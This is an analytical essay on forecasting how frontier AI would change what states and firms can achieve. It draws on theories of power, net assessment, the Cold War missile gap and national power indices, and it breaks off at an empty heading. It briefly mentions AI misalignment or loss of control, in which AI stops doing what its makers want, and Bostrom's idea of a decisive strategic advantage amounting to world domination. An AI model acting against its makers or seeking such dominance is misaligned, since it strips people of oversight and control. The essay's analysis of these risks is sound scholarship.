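# Forecasting how frontier AI would change what states and firms can achieve

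## What a forecast of AI and power has to predict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same system can write software, read through an archive, work on a mathematical proof and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments, companies and scholars now try to predict what such systems would let a state or firm do that it cannot do today. Some expect a country with a small lead in AI to end up dominating its rivals. Others expect distance, retaliation, slow institutions and people who refuse to obey to limit power about as much as they always have.

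Many of these forecasts depend on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of US-China rivalry from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. That is a lower bar, since a wide variety of tasks can be far fewer than most. Two people who both predict AGI by 2030 may therefore expect systems with quite different abilities.

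Companies build frontier AI, and at the end of 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

### Three questions that forecasts run together

Suppose a model can correctly mark every mobile missile launcher in all the satellite images taken in a day. That is an AI capability, which a test can establish. To destroy the launchers before they move, an air force would also need aircraft within range, fast communications and commanders who trust the model. Whether its government then gets the enemy to give up a province depends on the enemy and on whether the government chooses to try.

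A forecast of AI and power has to predict what AI will be able to do, what a particular state or firm will be able to do with it, and what that state or firm will actually bring about. People who test models have good evidence about what AI can do, but very little about what a state or firm could achieve with it. CNAS makes the same distinction when it argues that neither Washington nor Beijing would automatically gain dominance by building AGI. The state that had it would still need to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a cost that compared well with the alternatives, and this could sometimes prove unworkable.

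The word "power" hides the difference, because it can refer to the air force or to the surrender of the province.

### What a state has and what it gets

An old way of thinking treats power as a possession. In the eighteenth century, people estimated a state's power from its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies, according to *Power and International Relations*, a survey of the concept by the political scientist David Baldwin. Two influential modern theorists also defined power by resources. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), ranked states by their population and territory, natural resources, economy, military strength, and political stability and competence. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), counted only material assets, chiefly military ones, and placed armies above navies and air forces because armies take and hold land.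 This view appeals to forecasters because they can measure resources before anything has happened, and scholars have built numerical indices to do so.

Power can also be defined by outcomes. Dahl wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. What B would otherwise do matters most in this definition. A man on a street corner who orders every driver to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman at a junction who sends the traffic left does have some power, because most of it would otherwise have gone straight on.

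Dahl turned the idea into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B responds that way if A does not. A's power over B, for that act and that response, is

M = p₁ − p₂

If the US Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and with probability 0.1 without one, then M is 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the president has no power in the matter, whatever the dignity of the office. M can even fall below zero. (Dahl imagines a son who goes swimming precisely when his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn.)

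Applying the formula to AI requires a second subtraction. AI's contribution to a state's power over a neighbour is M with the AI minus M without it. A forecast that an AI-rich state will win concessions from its neighbour is not very informative without estimates of what the neighbour would have conceded anyway and what the state could already have extracted without AI.

In Dahl's scheme, resources are the "base" of power, which is "inert, passive" until somebody exploits it. For example, a president's base includes the right to appoint judges. Promising a judgeship to a wavering senator is the means, and the senator's vote is the response. Dahl thought studying bases was indispensable, but he held that it supports only inferences about power, which we can draw because differences in what actors have are likely to produce differences in how others respond.

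Waltz and Mearsheimer both knew this definition and rejected it. Waltz objected that it treats any failure to get one's way as proof of weakness. Mearsheimer's objection bears more directly on forecasting. He argued that if power exists only when a state exercises influence, nobody can measure it until the outcome is known. Baldwin calls this "simply wrong", and is right on the logic, because M is a difference between probabilities and people often estimate probabilities before the event. But Mearsheimer is partly right in practice. Anyone estimating p₁ for a war that nobody has fought, with weapons nobody has used, will have to rely heavily on what each side owns. Those resources are only evidence about the outcome, so it is a mistake to add them up and report the total as though it were the outcome.

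Hart (1976), in *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations*, divides power more finely, into control over resources, actors, and events. A state can have a lot of one kind and little of another. Hart points out that no single member of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, can raise the price of crude alone without losing buyers to cheaper sellers. A large exporter controls a great deal of oil but has little hold over any particular customer, who can buy elsewhere. Together with the other members, however, it can move the world price, an event that affects every customer.

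Sanctions also show that having more resources doesn't guarantee control over other actors. Britain was far larger and richer than Iceland in 1953, but when it tried economic pressure, Iceland took its trade to the Soviet Union. Rhodesia's trade fell steeply under sanctions from 1966 to 1968, but it still refused to change its constitution to give black people equal treatment. Hart preferred to measure control over events, partly because only that approach can measure what states achieve jointly, and partly on the assumption that states usually want resources or dependants for the results they bring. This approach also suits AI, because an alliance, or a government and several firms, may hold a lead jointly, and adding up one country's chips and models would miss what the group can do.

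### Power over whom, and about what

A statement about outcomes can be correct but too vague to use. Baldwin insists that a claim about A's power over B must specify its scope (which of B's actions A can affect) and its domain (who the Bs are, and how many). Japan may have more influence on economic questions than on military ones, while the reverse may be true of North Korea. Estimating Guatemala's potential power requires knowing whether the issue is a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade agreement with the United States. Baldwin's other dimensions include weight (the probability that A succeeds) and cost (to both A and B).

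These cannot be added into a single total. Dahl compared a professor who can make ten unwilling students attend an examination on a Friday afternoon with a police department that can stop about half the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying the time limit. He thought any answer to which has more power would be arbitrary, because no valid scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability.

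Means that serve one purpose well may be useless for another. Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) examines the "paradox of unrealized power", the repeated failure of strong states to get their way with weak ones, as the United States had just failed in Vietnam. One explanation is that the strong state had the right means but lacked the skill or will to use them well. Baldwin's own explanation is that its means were suited to a different purpose, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. Nuclear weapons can deter an attack on the homeland, but they cannot win over the population of a distant country. Baldwin notes that possessing them even hinders a state that wants one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations.

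Both explanations have counterparts in arguments about AI. If a country leads in AI but gains little from it, its ministries and firms may have been slow to use what they had, or it may have wanted something AI could not provide. Better organisation would help only in the first case.

A forecast of AI and power also depends heavily on fungibility, the ease with which a resource useful for one purpose can serve another. Money is highly fungible in a market because the same banknote can buy a meal or a book. Baldwin expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats to be among the more fungible political resources, but held that none of them comes close to money's fungibility in a market. Frontier AI may rank above them, since one model can work on both a weapon design and a tax code. Those who expect an AI lead to be decisive are in effect assuming that AI will prove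 more fungible than anything on Baldwin's list. A model's generality gives that assumption some support, but answering Baldwin would require showing that the model's owner can get many different people to do many different things.

The list of useful resources also changes over time. Baldwin notes that before the nineteenth century neither oil nor uranium gave anyone power, because nobody had a use for them. *National Power After AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that over the longer run AI may change which assets count, as the railways enriched countries that had the raw materials for steel. Analysts more commonly ask how much faster or stronger AI will make the aircraft and businesses that a country already has. The paper's example for AI is that algorithms that need a lot of data may favour authoritarian states, which already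 collect files on their own populations. If CSET is right, a forecast that ranks states by today's resources may go out of date because AI changes which resources matter.

### Realism, and the trouble that companies make for it

Waltz and Mearsheimer belong to realism, the school of international relations that explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. Realists reason that each state must see to its own survival because no world government makes and enforces rules. Since states also cannot be certain of one another's intentions, they watch one another's strength and try to have enough of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* recounts an early example of this thinking in Thucydides, who found the real cause of the Peloponnesian War in the growth of Athenian power and the fear it produced in Sparta.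 Mearsheimer restated the realist position in a 2026 article. India's World's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, a notice of that article, reports his view that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete".

This also explains why realists treat states as the main actors. States control the armies and have nobody else to rescue them. A firm may be richer than many countries, but it is subject to a state's laws and relies on a state's army for protection.

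A study guide from Oxford University Press describes power, as modern structural realists understand it, as the material capabilities that a state controls. It is unclear whether a frontier AI model on a company's servers in California fits this definition. Counting the model as American power assumes that the US government can direct the company, or take over the model, whenever it matters. Otherwise, the company has to be treated as an actor in its own right, which the theory does not provide for. A realist can answer that governments have commandeered private industry before and could do so again. Whether that answer works depends on how much companies can withhold from the states where they operate.

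### From a capable model to control over a rival

A chain of six conditions leads from a model in a laboratory to a rival's obedience: AI capability, usable application, adoption, greater resources, superiority over the rival, and control. "Control" here means a reliable and lasting ability to decide what other people, firms or governments do, which is more than the ability to defeat or harm them. This definition is stricter than Dahl's or Baldwin's usage, since both used the word as a loose synonym for power.

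Suppose an intelligence agency obtains a model that finds software flaws better than any other and, in tests, writes code that exploits them. These abilities are the model's capability. They have a usable application only if the flaws are present in the software versions a rival country runs, the agency can reach the rival's machines, and the attack does what the agency intends. Adoption means the agency uses the model routinely and at scale, with staff or automated systems to run the operations, legal authority for them, and superiors who accept the risk of discovery.

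If all this goes well, the agency has greater resources because it has more ways into the rival's networks, though any software update may remove some of them. Whether the agency has superiority also depends on the rival. The rival's engineers may by then be using a similar model to find and fix the same flaws, or the rival may be able to respond to a blackout with missiles.

Suppose the agency's government still has the advantage and demands that the rival withdraw its troops from a border region. For the threat to work, the rival has to believe it. A flaw the rival does not know about will not frighten it, and demonstrating the flaw would show the rival where to look. Even if the rival gives way, it may do so only until it has repaired its power stations. In Dahl's terms, p₁, the probability that the rival complies when threatened, might be high for only a week. Control would require p₁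 to stay high across many demands, despite the rival's strong incentive to lower it.

Confident forecasts are hard to justify for such a chain because the probabilities multiply. Six conditions have five links between them. If each link holds with probability 0.8, given that the earlier ones have held, a capable model leads to control about one time in three. At 0.95 per link, the figure is about 77 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the dispute is about how likely the links are to hold. Sceptics see five separate obstacles, each of which has disappointed people before. Those who expect decisive results reply that sufficiently advanced AI would raise all five probabilities together, because it would design the applications, run the agency that adopts them and plan the coercion. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, superiority sufficient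 for complete world domination.

AI can also change the balance of power without going through the steps of the chain in order. A government may yield to a rival because it believes the rival's AI is formidable, even before anyone has built an application. CNAS names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, downstream political effects, and large-scale misalignment or loss of control. Most forecasts focus on the first three. But AI can also take power away from its owner. Misalignment or loss of control, in which the AI no longer does what its makers want, could make a state weaker even if it had the best model in the world.

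## Setting limits on outcomes from capabilities, not intentions

In capability-based assessment, analysts judge what an actor could do from its resources, without relying on what it says or seems to intend. This gives them an upper or lower limit on plausible outcomes, not a prediction of the most likely one. They focus on resources because these are easier to forecast than intentions. Nobody knows what the leaders of China or the United States will want from AI in 2036, or even who they will be, but analysts can more easily estimate how many chips, shipyards and trained engineers each country could have by then.

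The case for working this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intentions are hidden, and they can change.
2. Means are visible, and they change slowly.
3. No actor can do what its means do not allow.
4. Therefore a forecast should first rule out what is infeasible, and only then ask which of the remaining outcomes is likely.

Mearsheimer's *Can China Rise Peacefully?* starts from much the same premises about intentions and means. He argues that capabilities are fairly easy to measure because they are mostly objects that people can see and count. Intentions are harder to know because they are in leaders' heads, and future intentions are harder still because it is almost impossible to know who will run a country in five years. He takes anarchy and the priority of survival from realism in general, and adds that all states have some capacity to attack and that they plan rationally. From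 these assumptions he derives offensive realism, the theory that great powers compete for as large a share of world power as they can get. In an interview in *Conversations in International Relations*, he explained that the theory has to assume hidden intentions because he thinks states would not compete for security unless they were unsure of one another. Waltz thought that anarchy and the wish to survive were enough to make them compete.

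Besides ruling out outcomes, Mearsheimer predicts that China, if its economy keeps growing, will try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere. That is a claim about what China will want, and a reader can reject it and still use his method. In *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, Slenzok (2025) argues that the premise of uncertain intentions is untenable if it means that states know nothing about one another's plans. If it means only that they can never be completely sure, it is true but too weak to support Mearsheimer's conclusions, because a small doubt about a friendly neighbour is a poor reason to arm against it. The weaker reading is still enough for setting bounds, since a bound covers unlikely intentions as well as likely ones.

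Military planners have a practical reason to work from capabilities. A submarine takes years to build and stays in service for decades, so a navy has to order one without knowing which governments it will face. The best-known American version is net assessment, which Defense One (2019) describes as comparing the opposing sides in an actual or potential conflict. Andrew Marshall, a strategist from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, set up the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1973 and ran it until 2015. CNAS's *Measures of Power* (2019) credits him with innovative work on planning for long, open-ended conflicts. When the Knowledge Services Center reviewed the literature on net assessment, the Pentagon had published no official definition, and writers disagreed about what the term covered. Many described it as a study of a country, its competitors,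 and their relative strengths and weaknesses.

*Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*, an essay on lessons from Marshall's office, reports that his staff followed simple trends, used wargames to explore the finer points, and seldom built very complex models. The essay's first rule is to look for asymmetries, where one side is strong or efficient and the other is not, which requires candour about one's own side. The Forge's *Net Assessment*, an article on an Australian defence site, cites the strategists Dibb and Brabin-Smith, who want net assessment to be a required part of Australian defence advice and to cover the weaknesses of Australia's own forces. Ten thousand drones are a much smaller threat to an army with good jamming equipment than to one without, so an assessment needs to cover an army's own defences as well as the number of enemy drones.

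### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The premise that means are visible proved wrong in a famous case from the early Cold War. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, dates the problem from August 1957, when the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). That autumn the Soviets also put the first two artificial satellites into orbit. American agencies could track the test flights but could not see whether Soviet factories were producing the missile in quantity or whether troops were installing it.

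The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a joint estimate from December 1957, projected how fast the Soviet Union could build up its missile force. It would probably have up to ten prototypes in service sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. From then, it could have 100 ICBMs in about a year and 500 in two or at most three years. In their 1958 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the agencies moved the dates back somewhat, with 500 missiles possible in 1961 or 1962. They explained in a footnote that they had chosen 100 and 500 arbitrarily to measure Soviet capacity, not to estimate probable stockpiles. They also said they had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs.

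The distinction disappeared in public debate. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, calls this an apples-and-oranges comparison, because it set the number of missiles the Soviets could deploy against the number the Americans planned to deploy. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) lists the same mismatch among the causes of the crisis and notes that the intelligence agencies made no such comparisons. More than a decade after McElroy's testimony, Marshall's office took on the work of comparing the two sides properly.

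Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

In January 1960 McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new ones were estimates of what the Soviets would probably do. The agencies set out their reasoning in a February 1960 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles ready to fire in mid-1961 would let the Soviet Union severely damage American bomber bases. But it could get that many only through a crash programme, which the agencies saw no sign of,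 and it would still have to expect retaliation. The Hyland panel, a group of outside missile experts, had expected 20 to 30 more test flights by July 1959, but by late August the Soviets had made only 15. The agencies therefore settled on 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented because he believed that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority and would keep building until they had it.

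Parkinson and Potter compare these projections with the number of launchers that later analysis found:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint projection for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times the real number. Thielmann counts even fewer missiles, with only two deployed at the end of 1960, and adds that the United States always had at least as many ICBMs in place as the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

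Much of the alarm of 1958 and 1959 came from mistaking possible production for a deployed force. In February 1960 the agencies were trying to estimate the probable force, but their projections were wrong partly because they misjudged what Soviet leaders had decided. Around 1958 those leaders had apparently chosen to deploy only a few SS-6s (the American name for their first ICBM) and wait for a smaller successor. The SS-6 was reliable but huge. It required enormous support facilities, and its extremely cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long. American analysts saw the test flights continue and reasonably took them as a sign that the missile was going into service.

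They also concluded, according to the CIA, that a lack of firm evidence of deployment could not mean a lack of deployment. That reasoning is fair when a deployment would leave no visible evidence, but a programme of this size should have been hard to hide. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated from American experience that deploying 500 missiles on the projected schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody had seen any sign of such an effort. In spring 1960 a joint working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. Air Force officers replied that the agencies were missing the evidence, and nobody could refute them because American spy planes had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

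Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap, with help from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, who called the gap a hoax. In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). They forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91.

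The agencies reached this forecast by counting building sites. For the high figure, they assumed that eight complexes of eight launchers each were already under construction, that the Soviets would begin four more by the end of the year, and that the time to bring a site into service would fall to about 18 months. Twelve complexes hold 96 launchers, which with the 25 already in place makes 121. For the low figure, they assumed eight complexes and ten existing launchers, which makes 74. The agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. Their forecast was right anyway, because it depended on how fast the Soviets could build, not on how many launchers they wanted.

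Events supported the premise that intentions can change more than the premise that capabilities are visible. After Khrushchev's colleagues overthrew him in 1964, they spent far more freely on the armed forces. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, American analysts in the 1960s failed to recognise the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match the United States. Their estimates were too low by about as many launchers as earlier estimates had been too high, though the error was a smaller percentage of the arsenal, which had grown much larger. Projections for the near term were more accurate than those for several years ahead. This fits the idea that capabilities change slowly, and suggests that a limit based on them remains reliable for a few years.

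The remaining premise is that no actor can do more than its means allow. This is true by definition if "means" covers everything the actor could use. In practice analysts count what it owns, and then the premise can be false, because states also borrow from allies, buy abroad and steal. New knowledge can also make old equipment do more. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) give the example of the marine chronometer, a clock for merchant shipping that let navigators work out their longitude. European navies could soon reach nations that had been out of their reach, so an analyst who had counted only warships would have set the limit on those navies too low. AI could have a similar effect, and it may be harder to see than a launch site. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make major discoveries possible inside a data centre, with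 very little for outsiders to observe. Whether AI capability is visible enough for this method depends on how well anyone can measure it.

### Whose weapons they are

Wendt (1995) raises a different objection in *Constructing International Politics*. He accepts that capabilities limit outcomes but denies that they explain whom states fear. He points out that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are its friends and the North Koreans are not. As a constructivist, he thinks that shared understandings shape what states want and whom they treat as enemies. He accepts all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions, including that no state can be completely certain of another's intentions, but holds that material capabilities explain nothing by themselves.

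Wendt is right that friendship affects which weapons a state fears, but his claim that material capabilities explain "nothing" is too strong. Friendship explains why Washington does not plan against British missiles, though it does not change how much damage they could do. A state with five warheads cannot destroy 500 cities, whatever its intentions.

The political scientist Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory falls between the two positions. Walt holds that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which need not be the most powerful one. How threatening a state looks depends on its power, its distance, its offensive strength, and what others think it intends. An analyst can largely assess the first three from inventories and maps, so Walt keeps most of capability-based assessment and adds perceived intentions. This matters for AI because two countries with equally good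 models could provoke very different reactions. A state that frightens its neighbours may drive them to ally against it, and it will then achieve less than its own capabilities would suggest.

### From faster research to a working system

Setting an upper bound on what AI could do for a state largely means finding the slowest thing the state would still have to do. Pruet and colleagues supply a good case to work through. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter attack because an enemy cannot find them. Suppose that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing go ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The US Navy plans twelve new missile submarines of the Columbia class. Before the last of them went on its first deployment, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's service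 life. (The dates imply that it would retire around 2080.)

The tenfold figure is a supposition, though not an outlandish one. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, whose stated goal is to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They contrast this with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI might slow science down, because researchers who get good predictions from a wrong theory may keep the theory longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but note that there are still very few measurements.

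Even if research does go ten times as fast, a navy cannot find submarines with research papers. Somebody has to build the sensors, lay them across an ocean, connect them and train people to act on what they detect. Suppose that research takes up a share p of the time from the start of a programme to a working system in the field. If AI makes the research s times as fast and changes nothing else, the programme takes

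(1 − p) + p/s

of its original time. The term 1 − p is everything other than research, which takes as long as before, and p/s is the shortened research. Take a 20-year programme with p = 0.5 and s = 10 (these numbers are only illustrative). The ten years of research shrink to one, the other ten years stay, and the total is 11 years, not 2. A programme that began in 2030 would deliver in 2041, compared with 2050 without AI. Speeding up the research further would hardly help, since even instant research would leave ten years of other work. Computer engineers use the same formula, under the name of Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. A larger research share makes much more difference. With p = 0.9, a tenfold speed-up brings the total down to 3.8 years.

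The result also changes greatly if AI speeds up building and testing. If AI makes all the other work b times as fast, the remaining share becomes (1 − p)/b. In the 20-year example, the total is six years if b = 2 and three years if b = 5. It falls to two years only if AI speeds up everything tenfold.

People who expect old limits to hold think b will stay close to 1. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it, and compared this to sitting down to a feast with your jaw wired shut. The slow effort to replace vulnerable encryption offers some support for this view. In 1994 a mathematician published a method by which a future quantum computer could break common codes, but the US standards institute didn't announce a competition for replacements until 2015. Pruet and colleagues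 judge that even if trustworthy replacements had appeared quickly, organisations would have needed many years to adopt them.

Those who expect an AI lead to be decisive can answer that advanced systems would choose designs that are easier to build, run automated factories and replace many sea trials with simulations. That could make b large, but some steps would still be hard to speed up. A ship can lay sensors across only so much seabed in a day, and testing whether they survive a winter takes the whole season. If steps like these add up to three years, the programme will take at least three years, however good the AI is.

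An upper bound on the threat therefore requires generous assumptions about b as well as s. The 11-year figure assumes that AI does nothing for shipyards and test ranges, so a navy that relied on it would be at risk if its rival used AI to speed up building or testing. The formula also assumes that the stages happen one after another and that the research succeeds, but the hoped-for sensor may be physically impossible. It leaves out submarine designers, who would have AI too, so a net assessment would need a second calculation of how quickly they could make their boats harder to find.

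### Reading a bound

A bound rules out some outcomes but does not show how likely the others are. If a working sensor network will take at least six years, success in the fifth year is impossible, but the chance of success by the tenth could be 1 per cent or 60 per cent. As Wendt writes, "Possibility is not probability." For example, he cannot be certain he will be safe walking to class, but that does not make an attack likely.

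An upper limit on capabilities can rule out an outcome when even that limit falls short of what the outcome requires. In February 1960, the agencies calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles to have a very high assurance of severely damaging the bomber bases. In September 1961, the Hyland panel judged that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 working launch pads. The panel could conclude, without knowing Khrushchev's plans, that this was not an adequate first-strike force.

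Some analysts now use capabilities to set limits on what AI could let states achieve. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) argues that AI is unlikely to lift any middle power into the top rank, because computing power, big AI companies and university computer science departments are concentrated in the existing superpowers. The paper's suggestion that human-level AI may be decades away already looks dated, but its argument about middle powers does not depend on that timeline. The argument assumes that frontier AI will keep needing resources on a scale that only the superpowers have. If a country could get most of the benefit from a model that anyone can download, the paper's limit on what middle powers can achieve would be too low.

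Upper bounds are often much looser than this, and a loose one can justify almost any fear. Thielmann later cites a 1998 commission under Donald Rumsfeld, which concluded that several emerging missile states could develop and deploy ICBMs within five years. A country with money and engineers could do many dangerous things in five years, so knowing that it could do one of them gives a government no reason to prepare for that one first. Thielmann also observes that the people who make such judgements often gain when others accept the most alarming version. The Air Force, whose figures were consistently the highest, stood to benefit from a Soviet missile threat. AI companies similarly stand to benefit if governments believe that AI will be powerful.

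In June 1961, Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, proposed that the estimate give both the largest ICBM force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had. Readers would then be less likely to mistake one for the other, but the probable figure could still be badly wrong. The State Department's own range for mid-1961 was 75 to 125 launchers, when the Soviet Union had four.

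## Measuring national power and AI capability

The agencies that counted Soviet missiles got the number wrong even though they agreed on what a missile was. Comparing whole countries is harder because it also requires deciding what to count and how much weight to give each item.

The best-known attempt is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. The political scientist J. David Singer devised it for the Correlates of War project, which he founded in 1963 to study war statistically. For each of six quantities, the analyst works out the state's share of the world total. The index is the mean of the six shares:

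CINC = (TPR + UPR + ISPR + ECR + MER + MPR) / 6

TPR is the state's share of world population, UPR its share of world urban population, ISPR of iron and steel production, ECR of energy consumption, MER of military spending and MPR of military personnel. The shares of each quantity add up to one across all states, so the scores do too. A state's score can therefore fall even when the state grows, if others grow faster.

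In 2007 China scored 0.199, about 40 per cent higher than the United States at 0.142. North Korea (0.0129) scored higher than Canada (0.0107), and Myanmar's score was nearly twice Israel's. All six quantities have equal weight and three of them are counts of people, so countries with large populations and armies score very high.

Other indices use different components. In the 1970s Ray Cline, a former CIA analyst, proposed adding a state's critical mass (population and territory), economic strength and military strength, then multiplying the total by the sum of its strategic purpose and national will. A rich country with neither purpose nor will would score close to zero. Since the 1980s Chinese scholars have worked on "comprehensive national power", which combines material resources with science, education, diplomacy and the quality of government. These broader measures are closer to what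 people mean by a powerful country. But analysts have to choose the weights and, for something like will, invent the scores as well, so they can easily produce the ranking they expected.

### Gross and net resources

Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) makes a more basic objection, that most indices count a state's gross resources without deducting what it must spend to keep itself going. Beckley argues that power depends on what is left after production, welfare and security costs. A country with a billion poor people produces a lot of food, but its people eat it. An army cannot send abroad the soldiers it needs to guard long land borders and hold down restive provinces.

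Nobody publishes accounts of what states have left over, so Beckley uses a rough proxy, which is GDP multiplied by GDP per head. With N for population, that is

GDP × (GDP / N) = GDP² / N

GDP is a proxy for the size of the economy, and GDP per head is a proxy for its efficiency. If two countries have the same GDP, the one with half as many people scores twice as high.

Beckley tested the proxy on four long rivalries in which one side had more gross resources and the other had more net resources: Britain and China from 1839, Japan and China from 1874, Germany and Russia from 1891, and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The side with more net resources came out ahead each time. CINC ranked the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1980s, shortly before the Soviet collapse. Beckley also found that his proxy predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and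 disputes over two centuries better than gross measures did. When he substituted it for the usual measures in recent studies from leading journals, most of the studies' models fit their data better.

Estimates of national power depend heavily on the measure used. In 2007, China scored 40 per cent higher than the United States on CINC, while on Beckley's proxy the United States had about seventy times China's score at market exchange rates. Adjusting for China's lower prices reduces that ratio to closer to ten.

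Such a wide range suggests that the proxy has problems of its own. Ireland's GDP includes large profits that foreign companies book there for tax reasons, and at 2023 market rates the formula makes Ireland roughly eight times as powerful as Indonesia. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, instead subtract the cost of keeping the population alive from GDP and call the remainder surplus domestic product. For example, a country with a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year and a country with 50 million who each produce $40,000 both have a GDP of $2 trillion. By Beckley's proxy, the richer country is twenty times as strong. If subsistence costs $1,000 per person a year, the richer country has a surplus of $1.95 trillion and the poorer one has $1 trillion, which makes the richer country about twice as strong. Both methods measure net resources, but their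 estimates of the richer country's advantage differ by a factor of about ten.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the usual ratio of two states' CINC scores was barely better than guessing at predicting who prevails in military disputes. They then trained a machine-learning model on past dispute outcomes and the same six quantities that CINC weights equally, and it did about ten times better. The six quantities evidently contain useful information that the simple average loses.

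Beckley seems right that gross totals mislead, though his proxy is too crude to measure by how much. None of these measures would have predicted the American failure in Vietnam, since all of them put the United States far ahead of North Vietnam.

Carroll and Kenkel could estimate the weights in their measure of national power from two centuries of disputes between states, but there is no comparable record for estimating how much a frontier model adds to a state's power.

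### Why AI is harder to count than steel

AI barely affects the old indices. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, whose computing equipment drew an estimated 946 megawatts. Running all year, it would use about 0.005 per cent of the world's energy. Because energy use is one of six measures averaged in the CINC score, this would add about 0.00001 to the American score, roughly São Tomé and Príncipe's entire score in 2007.

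Adding an AI component would be difficult because a trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a tonne of steel used in a tank is not available for a bridge. One country can spend billions training a model that another downloads or steals. And since one model can serve many purposes, a count of models is little guide to what a state is using them for.

Countries also rent computing across borders. Clancy and Naugle (2026) report in *AI Sovereignty* that on 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, while debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. An American company owned the Emirati sites, which customers in other countries could rent, and only that company could cut those customers off. Only the Emirates, as host, could defend the buildings. An index could reasonably credit the computing to the United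 States, the Emirates or the customers' countries.

Much AI capability is hidden inside companies and is harder to observe from outside than the activity of a steelworks. Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes a letter of 30 November 2026 to the British prime minister from the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The letter warned that laboratories increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments risk learning late what AI can do. Governments also depend on companies for access to the models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

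What a model can do depends partly on how much computing power its owner uses to run it. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks a model fails at with little reasoning become possible when it has enough computing power to work through them. A tester who gives the model little computing power will therefore underestimate what a government could do with it by using much more.

### Chips and data centres

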